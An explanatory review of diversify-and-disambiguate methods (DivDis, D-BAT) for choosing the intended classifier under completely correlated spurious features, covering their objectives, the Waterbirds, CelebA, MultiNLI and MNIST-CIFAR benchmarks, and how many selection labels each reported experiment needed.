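# How many labels it takes to pick the intended classifier from a diverse ensemble: the reported counts and whether they transfer

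## Ambiguous training data and the benchmarks built to study it

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. Its training data are ambiguous, or underspecified, when the intended rule and at least one other rule fit them equally well. This becomes a problem when new inputs differ from the training data and the rules give different answers. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to address this by training a set of classifiers that all fit the data but disagree on new inputs, then using a few additional labels to pick one.

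*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces the idea with cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background will both get every photograph right, and more photographs of the same kind will never separate them. Given a photograph of a cow in a desert, the animal classifier predicts "cow" and the background classifier predicts "camel", so the correct label for that single photograph rules out the background classifier.

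The same paper describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis would be useful.

### Terms

The source data are the labelled training examples. The target pool is a set of unlabelled inputs from the new setting, including cows in deserts. The methods use this pool both to make classifiers disagree and to draw the few points that a person will label. In the cow example, the background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the source data but not in the data the classifier will face. The intended classifier uses the feature the designers meant it to use, which here is the animal.

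A head is one of the classifiers trained on the same source data. The term fits DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, because its classifiers share one neural network and differ only in the last layer. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) presents D-BAT, a method developed at the same time in which each head is a separate model.

A spurious feature is completely correlated with the label if it predicts every source label. If a few cows stand on sand, the correlation is incomplete, and those cows are labelled evidence against the background rule that a training method can weight more heavily. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) observe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that most work on spurious correlations relies on such exceptions, which are absent when the correlation is complete.

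Lee and colleagues put this formally. Let F be the set of classifiers that a network could represent and L(f) the expected loss of classifier f on the source distribution. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

If the loss simply counts mistakes, two members of this set can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. Held-out source data therefore gives almost no basis for choosing between them. Under complete correlation, the background classifier belongs to the set even at ε = 0. The information needed to choose has to come from the target pool, which shows where the candidates differ, and from labels on those points, which show which candidate is right.

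The disagreement rate is the share of the target pool on which the competing explanations give different answers. Daniels and colleagues call it the mix rate, and with more than two explanations they count every input on which at least two of them differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) instead uses the spurious ratio, the proportion of points on which a spurious classifier agrees with the correct labelling. A spurious ratio of 1 means complete correlation, and 0.5 means that the spurious classifier carries no information about the label. With two explanations, the disagreement rate is one minus the spurious ratio.

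### Why ordinary training returns only one explanation

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a single classifier until its average error on the source data is low. When several rules fit that data, the one it learns depends largely on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard gradient-based training to settle on the simplest rule that works. If the spurious feature is simpler than the intended one, as a patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow, ERM tends to produce the wrong classifier.

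*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the bias toward simple features can be extreme. The paper measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. Networks were trained on synthetic data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, each fully predictive of the label. They relied only on the simple feature, and scrambling all the others had no effect. In another experiment, the simple feature was noisy and predicted only 95% of labels, while the complex ones predicted all of them. The networks still used the simple feature, which lowered their accuracy by five percentage points.

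In experiments by Shah and colleagues, pooling the predictions of many independently trained networks did not fix this either. The ensembles stayed just as insensitive to the complex features because every member relied on the same simple one. This is why there is interest in methods that force heads to differ. The paper hypothesizes that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones, but its synthetic data could not establish this.

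### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the most common benchmark in this literature in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, terns and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, so the background is a strong but imperfect spurious feature.

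Bird type and background together define four groups. *Just Train Twice*, a 2021 paper on a training method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, calls the two matching groups the majority and the two mismatched groups the minority, and researchers still use these names.

Published descriptions of their sizes conflict, so the sizes need checking. *ExMap* (2024) lists training groups of 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images, which add up to the 4,795 that Sagawa and colleagues report. The appendix to *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives the same four numbers but assigns them to different birds.

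| Group | Training images | As given by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3,498 |

Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which settles which reading is correct; the 95% rule holds under both. If those 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, there must be roughly 1,100 waterbirds, and only the group of 1,057 is the right size to be the waterbirds on water. The appendix has therefore swapped the two kinds of bird in both the majority and minority groups. The error probably affects only the description, because the numbers match the standard split.

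In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore right on half of those images, and the bird rule and the background rule disagree on the other half. Sagawa and colleagues chose the even split because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy.

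*MaskTune* (2022) reports that a number of landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and its developers released a corrected version. The uncorrected labels still appear in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), where a species list marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water species. The likely cause is a careless text match, since all three names contain "tern", the name of a seabird on the original list. Such errors have little effect on an average over thousands of images, but they could matter more when only a handful of labels are used to choose which head to keep.

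### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide complete reliance on a spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average accuracy on Waterbirds by the sizes of the training groups. By this measure, a classifier that used only the background would score 95%, even though it would score zero on waterbirds in a forest.

Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across groups defined by both label and spurious feature. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an image network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group. So it had learned something about birds but relied heavily on the background.

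### CelebA, MultiNLI and MNIST-CIFAR

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with attributes such as hair colour and smiling. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, the smallest group. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Because these images are not composites like the bird images, the researchers could not produce more examples of a rare combination, and the evaluation data keep the proportions of the original collection.

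MultiNLI is a language task in which the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The crowdworkers who produced the data tended to write contradictions with words such as "never" and "nothing", so a classifier can use negation words as a shortcut to the label "contradiction". Dividing each of the three labels into examples with and without a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Here the gap was narrower, with 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

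MNIST-CIFAR is an artificial dataset. Shah and colleagues made each image by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero always sits above a car, and in the other a one always sits above a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pairs. All four used only the digit, and randomising the vehicle half had no effect on their outputs. The vehicles were also learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

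*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) pairs all ten digits with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the network again relies mainly on the digits. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a technique, based on how a network's spectrum changes, that finds networks that use the CIFAR half. So simplicity bias looks like a strong default of standard training rather than a limit on what networks can learn.

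### The completely correlated versions

Of these datasets, only MNIST-CIFAR originally has a complete correlation. Lee and colleagues created the same difficulty in other datasets by deleting the minority groups from the source data, and marked the results with the suffix CC. They left the target data unchanged, with every group present, and used the original validation set as the unlabelled target pool.

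For Waterbirds, the deletion removes the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. These 240 images are only 5% of the training set, and 4,555 remain, but removing them has a large effect. Ordinary training on the resulting dataset, Waterbirds-CC, reached 7.0% worst-group accuracy, far below chance and roughly as expected from a classifier that relies on the background. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues designed to protect the worst group, reached 47.1%. It gives more weight to groups with high error, but the groups that would have helped had been removed.

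CelebA-CC is less closely tied to its parent than the name suggests, since none of its four tasks involves blond hair. Each task pairs a label with a spurious feature: slightly open mouth with lipstick, "attractive" with smiling, wavy hair with high cheekbones, and heavy makeup with big lips.

A result on "CelebA" from another paper is therefore not directly comparable with one on CelebA-CC. The simpler attribute in a pair is also less obvious here than with birds and forests.

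The word "complete" does not quite fit MultiNLI-CC. Lee and colleagues appear to have kept three labels, since their random-guessing baseline is 33.3%, and the presence or absence of negation words cannot by itself predict three labels. It can at most identify the contradictions, so telling entailed pairs from neutral ones still requires reading them. Daniels and colleagues use a version with two labels, which avoids this problem.

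For MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues kept the correlated pairs as source data and built a target pool in which digits and vehicles are uncorrelated. They took the vehicle as the intended feature. Ordinary training did no better than 50% on this target, which is what a classifier of digits would score. They also tried mixing some uncorrelated pairs into the source data, and called the degree of mixing the "mix ratio". This ratio describes the source data, whereas the similarly named "mix rate" of Daniels and colleagues describes the target.

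The target proportions are also a design choice. Daniels and colleagues varied the disagreement rate from 0.1 to 1.0 in six completely correlated datasets, including Waterbirds-CC. In the standard Waterbirds-CC pool, the disagreement rate is one half, so an image drawn at random has an even chance of showing a bird against the wrong background.

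## How disagreeing heads are trained and how one is chosen

DivDis and D-BAT both train their heads to differ on the target pool. DivDis makes the heads' predictions statistically independent, so that knowing one head's prediction doesn't help guess another's. D-BAT trains each new head to contradict the earlier ones.

### The DivDis objective

Lee and colleagues train all the heads at once, two in most experiments, with a loss made of three terms.

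The cross-entropy term is computed on the labelled source data. For each example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head assigns to the correct label, so it is close to zero when the head is confident and right, and large when the head is confident and wrong. Ordinary training uses only this term, which does not counteract simplicity bias.

The mutual information term uses the target pool and needs no labels. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let p_i(a) be the share of the pool to which head i gives label a, and let p_ij(a, b) be the share to which head i gives label a while head j gives label b. Then

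I(i, j) = Σ_{a,b} p_ij(a, b) log [ p_ij(a, b) / ( p_i(a) p_j(b) ) ].

If the heads are independent, p_ij(a, b) equals p_i(a) p_j(b) for every pair of labels, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is too. Otherwise the sum is positive. For two heads that each predict the labels 0 and 1 equally often, the values are:

| Relation between the heads | Both 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Both 1 | Mutual information |
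|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Exact opposites | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Identical heads and opposite heads get the same value, because in both cases one prediction determines the other. The value is lowest when the heads agree on half of the pool. Since real heads output probabilities, Lee and colleagues estimate p_ij(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each input and averaging over a batch.

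A head can also bring its mutual information to zero in a useless way, by giving every target input the same label. The third term, a regulariser, discourages this by comparing the head's label proportions on the pool with chosen proportions q:

R(i) = Σ_a p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / q(a) ].

If the source and target are likely to have similar label proportions, q can come from the source data. The term is optional. Leaving it out lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 82.4% to 77.5%, but made almost no difference on the CelebA-CC task that pairs an open mouth with lipstick. The choice of q does not seem to matter much. On Waterbirds, a value as far off as 0.1 still gave close to 80%.

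The full loss is a weighted sum:

Σ_i CE(i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(i),

where CE(i) is the cross-entropy of head i. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 in most experiments and to 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC. Each training step processes one batch of source data and one from the target pool, so it costs about twice as much as a step of ordinary training.

On a toy problem whose inputs are points in a square, the cross-entropy falls first. For roughly the first hundred steps, the two heads have nearly the same decision boundary, and their mutual information rises. The mutual information then falls as their boundaries diverge.

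### Why Lee and colleagues chose independence

Lee and colleagues reject the simpler design of rewarding heads for contradicting each other, because two heads can disagree completely while using the same feature. Their extreme example pairs any classifier for a yes-or-no label with an "adversary" that gives the opposite answer on every target input. In the cow example, one head would answer "cow" for grass and the other "camel", and neither would have learned anything about the animal. The mutual information term gives this pair the worst possible score.

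Independence also extends more naturally to larger sets of heads. With two labels, three heads cannot all disagree with each other on the same input, because at least two must predict the same label. But any number of heads can be pairwise independent if the pool is large enough.

A head could also bring both the mutual information and the regulariser in the DivDis loss to zero without using a new feature, by returning the same probabilities q for every target input. Only training on the source data discourages this, because a head that has learned to recognise birds or backgrounds in the source images will normally recognise them in the target images too, unless the network can easily tell the two sets apart.

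### The D-BAT objective

Pagliardini and colleagues derive their loss from a worst case. Let h₁ be a trained classifier and H the set of all classifiers that fit the source data as well as possible. Assume that the intended classifier h* belongs to H. If D(h, h′) is the share of target inputs on which two classifiers differ, then

D(h₁, h*) ≤ max D(h₁, h₂), taken over all h₂ in H.

The left side is the error of h₁ on the target, which can't be computed without target labels. The right side involves only predictions. Its maximum is reached by the classifier that fits the source data and disagrees with h₁ as often as possible. In the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how classifiers carry over from one setting to another, this kind of quantity is called a discrepancy. The inequality limits how wrong h₁ can be, but it does not show that h₂ is right.

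Two changes turn this into something a network can learn. D-BAT minimises a measure of agreement instead of maximising disagreement, and it replaces the strict requirement that h₂ belong to H with the usual loss on source data. The second model therefore minimises

source loss of h₂ + α × (average of A(x) over the pool),

where α sets the weight of the disagreement. For two labels,

A(x) = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

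and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each label for input x. The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels, drawn independently from the two models' predictions, would differ.

Suppose h₁ is certain that an image shows a landbird. Then A is about 0.01 if h₂ gives "waterbird" a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. If h₁ instead gives each label 50%, A is 0.69 whatever h₂ predicts, so the image doesn't push h₂ toward either label.

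D-BAT trains its models one after another. It trains h₁ in the ordinary way, then keeps h₁ fixed while training h₂. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the two together but found this unstable. On a toy problem, joint training produced two moderately complex classifiers and did not find the simplest one. They wanted to keep the simplest one because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, so the simple rule may be the intended one.

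With more than two labels, D-BAT takes the label that one model favours and groups all the others together. With more than two models, it averages A over all the earlier ones. If there are only two labels and h₁ and h₂ confidently contradict each other on an input, this average is lowest when the third model gives each label a probability of 50%, so minimising it pushes the third model towards indecision on that input.

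The weight α ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 1 across the experiments. Large networks needed small values, which Pagliardini and colleagues attribute to these networks' ability to disagree on the pool without using a new feature. Small values also worked better when the pool resembled the source data, because a large α could force h₂ to contradict h₁ where h₁ was right.

The pool can come from a different setting than the one where the classifier will be used. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained on digits paired with cars or trucks and used a pool of digits paired with other CIFAR-10 categories, such as frogs and cats. The second model still improved on ordinary training, but by less than with a pool of cars and trucks.

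The logarithm in A replaces a plain count of disagreements, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) asked whether minimising such a replacement also optimises the count. They note that D-BAT was introduced without a guarantee that it does, and they prove one for the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the new model gives to the old model's label. D-BAT's formula reduces to this loss when h₁ is fully confident, so the guarantee should carry over to that case. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so it is a check on the formula more than on any particular network.

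### The second model on a four-row table

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in one very small case, their loss makes the second model learn the feature that the first did not. Each object has a colour c and a shape s, each of which is 0 or 1. In the source data, the colour, shape and label are always equal. The first model has learned colour alone. The pool contains only objects whose colour and shape differ, half with c = 0 and s = 1 and half with c = 1 and s = 0.

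| Colour c | Shape s | Where it occurs | First model | Second model | What determines the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Source, label 0 | 0 | 0 | The source label |
| 1 | 1 | Source, label 1 | 1 | 1 | The source label |
| 0 | 1 | Pool, no label | 0 | 1 | Disagreement with the first model |
| 1 | 0 | Pool, no label | 1 | 0 | Disagreement with the first model |

Because the first model is certain of its answers, the average of A over the pool is

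½ [ −log P₂(1 | c = 0, s = 1) − log P₂(0 | c = 1, s = 0) ],

where P₂ is the second model's probability. This reaches zero only when both probabilities are 1. The second model's answers then equal the shape in every row.

Four rows can be labelled with zeros and ones in 16 ways, and four of those labellings match the source labels. One follows colour and one follows shape. The third gives 1 only when colour and shape are both 1, and the fourth gives 1 when either is 1. On the two rows where colour and shape differ, the third and fourth each agree once with the first model, which follows colour, so only the shape labelling contradicts it on both.

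The result depends on what the pool contains. As worded, the theorem spreads the pool evenly over every combination of colour, shape and label that is absent from the source, which would include matching objects with the wrong label. The proof instead puts all the weight on the two mixed rows. On a matching object, the second model cannot both give the source label and contradict the first. If the pool contained matching objects, A would grow without limit as both models became confident of the correct answer.

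### The dispute over mutual information

Pagliardini and colleagues criticise the DivDis measure partly because estimating mutual information takes all of the pool, or at least a very large part of it, whereas A is a sum over single inputs and works on small batches. Lee and colleagues did estimate mutual information on batches, and their heads still separated, so batching seems to add noise rather than make the measure unusable.

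The more serious objection is that two heads that are exact opposites have no diversity when measured by mutual information, even though they differ on every input. Lee and colleagues consider this property an advantage.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested mutual information on the toy problem from the DivDis paper. The source data fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters of a square, with one class in each. Either a horizontal or a vertical boundary separates the classes, and the vertical one is the intended answer. They kept the first classifier's boundary horizontal and rotated the second's. Disagreement was greatest when the second boundary was vertical, but mutual information was lowest when that boundary was diagonal. They concluded that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use".

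However, they drew their pool only from the two quarters without source data. Lee and colleagues specify a pool that covers the whole square. Their main text describes the other two quarters as the ambiguous ones, which may explain the mismatch. It changes the answer, as the values for evenly spread points show:

| Pool | Second boundary | Disagreement with the horizontal boundary | Mutual information |
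|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters | Vertical (intended) | 100% | 0.69 |
| Two quarters | Diagonal | 50% | 0 |
| Whole square | Vertical (intended) | 50% | 0 |
| Whole square | Diagonal | 25% | 0.13 |

Minimising mutual information selects the wrong boundary on the two-quarter pool and the right one on the whole square. A plain count of disagreements favours the vertical boundary on both, as long as the second classifier must fit the source labels. But D-BAT does not strictly enforce that condition. Its loss also uses a logarithm instead of a plain count, which penalises confident agreement very heavily, and the vertical and horizontal boundaries agree on half the points in the whole square.

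*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* analyzes this for linear classifiers that are fully confident. D-BAT finds the intended boundary on the two-quarter pool, and a version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence finds it on the whole square. Each method fails on the other's pool, so both criticisms are correct, but for different pools. On the whole square, D-BAT's second classifier becomes the exact opposite of the first, the adversary Lee and colleagues warned about, even if that means misclassifying source data.

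Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. It fails to produce diverse features when a network can learn to tell source data from pool data more easily than it can learn another feature. The network could then keep its old rule on the source data and reverse it on the pool.

Later methods measure disagreement in different ways. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), which deals with unlabelled data containing outliers, minimises mutual information between pairs of heads. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. It measures disagreement by the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows as the heads' predictions for an input move away from their average. For two heads, this divergence is largest when they are confident and opposed,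 so it is closer to D-BAT.

### How DivDis chooses a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the trained heads.

Their default is active querying, which looks for the inputs on which the heads differ most. Every input x in the pool gets a disagreement score,

score(x) = Σ_{i≠j} | f_i(x) − f_j(x) |,

where f_i(x) is the prediction of head i. Suppose two heads give the probability that an image shows a waterbird. If their answers are 0.98 and 0.03, they differ by 0.95 and the image ranks near the top. If the answers are 0.98 and 0.90, it ranks near the bottom. A person labels the m images with the highest scores, where m is small compared with the pool. DivDis then counts how many of these m labels each head predicted correctly and keeps the head with the highest accuracy.

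When two heads disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right, so each true label favors one head over the other. Accuracy on these examples is useful for ranking the heads but is a poor guide to how well they will perform. On Waterbirds-CC, a head that used only the background would be wrong on every image where it disagreed with a perfect bird classifier, but right on half of the whole pool.

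With more heads, the score favours inputs that split them evenly. If four heads give confident answers to a yes-or-no question, a two-against-two split has four disagreeing pairs, and a three-against-one split has three. The even split is useful because a correct label then counts against two heads, whichever answer is correct.

Random querying labels inputs drawn at random from the pool and compares the heads' accuracy in the same way. It usually needs more labels, because the heads will agree on many of the inputs, and these cannot separate them. However, the inputs can be labelled before training, since their selection does not depend on the heads. The same labels could also be used to compare a new set of heads later, whereas active querying might select different inputs after each training run.

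The remaining approach needs no target labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's prediction. On a source image from MNIST-CIFAR, both heads predict the same label, but one relies on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can choose the right head from that single image. Lee and colleagues suggest that software could also make the comparison, using datasets in which people have already outlined the objects.

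This works only if the competing features occupy different parts of the image. It suits birds and backgrounds, but would probably be much less useful for the CelebA-CC task with the open mouth and lipstick, because both heads would highlight the mouth.

A person can also choose a classifier by looking at the disagreements without labelling each one. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and it learned to use brightness. Their algorithm, which the post does not describe in detail, then produced a second classifier. They found that looking at the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most was enough to tell which classifier detected tanks. This method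 uses the same kind of input as active querying, but the person judges the rule behind the predictions as well as the individual answers.

### How D-BAT chooses a head

Pagliardini and colleagues keep whichever of the two models is more accurate on labelled validation data. This works only if the validation data break the link between the spurious feature and the label. Their validation sets for the artificial datasets do this because the spurious feature is random, and the standard Waterbirds validation set does so because its backgrounds are evenly split. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for cancer detection, the validation images come from a different hospital than the training images.

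D-BAT can also average the models' predictions instead of choosing one model. Where two models confidently contradict each other, the average is close to 50% for each label, which is a useful warning that the input is ambiguous but does not resolve the ambiguity. Selecting a model by validation accuracy does resolve it, using the whole labelled validation set rather than a fixed number of queries like the m in DivDis.

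## The label counts each experiment reports

The counts in the DivDis experiments cover only selection labels, the target labels that DivDis uses to choose between heads after training. In most experiments, Lee and colleagues trained two heads and used 16 actively queried labels to choose between them. In the two simplest tasks, they used one label.

With two heads, DivDis keeps either the better head or the worse one. Once there are enough labels to identify the better head, more labels don't change the result, because selection does not alter the heads. A low count therefore means that the heads were easy to rank, but the selected head may still be inaccurate.

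### One label or sixteen

The toy problem, with points in a square, needed one label. A horizontal and a vertical boundary disagree on half of the square, so labeling one point from that half is enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues also trained 20 heads on this problem to see whether they would cover all the straight boundaries that fit the source data. Their list of settings gives one label for the toy problem as a whole, but that count applies only to the two-head version. One yes-or-no label could not identify the best of 20 heads, because it only divides them into those that were right and those that were wrong, and an even split would still leave ten tied.

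Lee and colleagues compared active and random querying on MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a digit to a vehicle. They needed one label to find the better head with active querying and about 32 with random querying. The chosen head classified over 75% of the target images correctly by vehicle, while ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT (*Just Train Twice*) did no better than 50%.

The task suits active querying because digits and vehicles are uncorrelated in the target pool, so about half of the images show a digit from one class and a vehicle from the other. But a head that misclassifies up to a quarter of the vehicles can also be wrong on an image where the heads disagree. One label was enough because the better head happened to be right on the image where the two heads differed most.

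For Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Lee and colleagues used 16 labels and report that this was enough to find the better of two heads. Because they chose 16 in advance, fewer labels might also have worked. They tested this on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC by trying 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labels with both kinds of querying. For MultiNLI-CC, they report only the 16-label setting.

### Accuracy of the chosen head

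The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the completely correlated tasks. DivDis used 16 actively queried labels in each.

| Task | Label | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird type | Background | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | "Attractive" | Smiling | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
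| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | – | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | – | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Lee and colleagues list JTT results in two appendix tables that contradict each other. One covers Waterbirds-CC, two CelebA-CC tasks and MultiNLI-CC, and the other covers all four CelebA-CC tasks. The second gives JTT 26.5% on CelebA-CC-1 and 51.2% on CelebA-CC-2, which are the first table's values for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC-1. The average accuracies are shifted by one place in the same way. This looks like a copying error, so the JTT values above come from the first table. The table above omits the second table's figures for the remaining two tasks, 34.0% and 49.3%, because nothing confirms them.

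DivDis had the highest worst-group accuracy in five of the six tasks. However, JTT and Group DRO are weak baselines here, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Both rely on minority examples, which the source data lack, and neither uses the unlabelled pool.

Accuracy with the same 16 labels ranged from 67.1% to 85.6%. Removing the regulariser from training, with the number of labels unchanged, lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 67.4% on CelebA-CC-4 and from 71.5% to 67.6% on MultiNLI-CC.

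On MultiNLI-CC, DivDis led JTT and Group DRO by more than 30 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy was similar across the three methods, at 79.9% for DivDis, 80.0% for JTT and 79.1% for Group DRO.

### Where DivDis did worse

CelebA-CC-3 is the exception in the table. The chosen head's worst-group accuracy was almost five points below that of ordinary training and more than 16 points below that of Group DRO. Ordinary training also had higher average accuracy than the chosen head (87.0% versus 80.6%).

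This is likely because the intended feature was already the easier one to learn. A classifier that used only cheekbones would get almost every mismatched image wrong, so an ordinary classifier with 71.9% accuracy on its worst group must have relied mostly on hair. Simplicity bias helped in this case, and forcing the heads to differ probably made both of them worse. With the minority groups deleted, only one group remains for each label, so Group DRO can only balance the two labels, which seems to have been enough.

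If neither DivDis head was as good as the ordinary classifier, more selection labels would not have fixed this, but adding the ordinary classifier as a third candidate might have. D-BAT does something similar, because its first model comes from ordinary training and remains a candidate.

Lee and colleagues also tested the original Waterbirds and CelebA, whose source data include some minority examples. The results depend on how each method's settings were tuned, and tuning uses additional target labels. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after tuning for either worst-group or average accuracy. CVaR DRO concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased network to find examples that contradict the bias.

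| Task | Tuned for | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | Average | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

On Waterbirds, DivDis was close to JTT when group labels were used for tuning and well ahead when they weren't. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% either way, which was the best of the four methods without group labels for tuning but the worst with them.

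The group sizes suggest why the results on CelebA were poor. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists 71,629 women without blond hair among the 162,770 training images. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be wrong on 45% of the training set. Gender is a useful clue to hair colour, but it isn't a competing explanation of the labels the way background is on Waterbirds, where background predicts 95% of them. Lee and colleagues state that the heads will not be diverse if only one function can achieve low training loss, and ordinary CelebA seems close to that case.

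LaBonte and colleagues make the broader claim that DivDis and D-BAT are suited to complete correlations and that both underperform when the correlation is weaker. The CelebA result supports this claim, but the Waterbirds result is less clear.

### The same selection step on an ordinary ensemble

Active querying could in principle choose between any two classifiers, even two trained normally from different random starting points. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC. They also tested their own implementation of a 2021 method by Damien Teney and colleagues, which encourages ensemble members to respond to different changes in the input. Every method had two heads or members.

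| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% ± 1.0 |
| Teney and colleagues' method | 33.4% ± 1.6 |
| Ordinary ensemble with the DivDis selection step | 36.0% ± 1.2 |
| DivDis | 82.4% ± 1.9 |

Selection improved the ordinary ensemble by 1.2 points, which is within the reported uncertainty. Both members had presumably learned to rely on the background, so the better one was still a poor bird classifier. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that independently trained networks tend to share the same simple feature. A few labels are enough only if training has already produced a head that classifies well.

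However, part of the difference could come from seeing the new images rather than from the mutual information loss, because DivDis trained on the unlabelled target pool and the ordinary ensemble did not. A comparison with an ensemble trained on the pool with a different unsupervised objective would have helped separate the two effects.

The ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, but Lee and colleagues report 7.0% for a single ordinary classifier on the same task. Combining two classifiers that share a bias would not normally make so large a difference, so the setups may have differed in some other way. The gap between DivDis and either baseline is large.

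### Four labels against 128

In their sweep on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues report that DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two other methods with 128. They present the results as curves, without a table of accuracies for each label count.

For the first of the two baselines, Lee and colleagues added N labelled images from the minority groups to the completely correlated source set and trained a classifier on everything in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds-CC, 128 extra images make up 2.7% of the enlarged training set. The original Waterbirds has 240 minority images, and Sagawa and colleagues still reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group with ordinary training, so it would be surprising if 128 images did much better.

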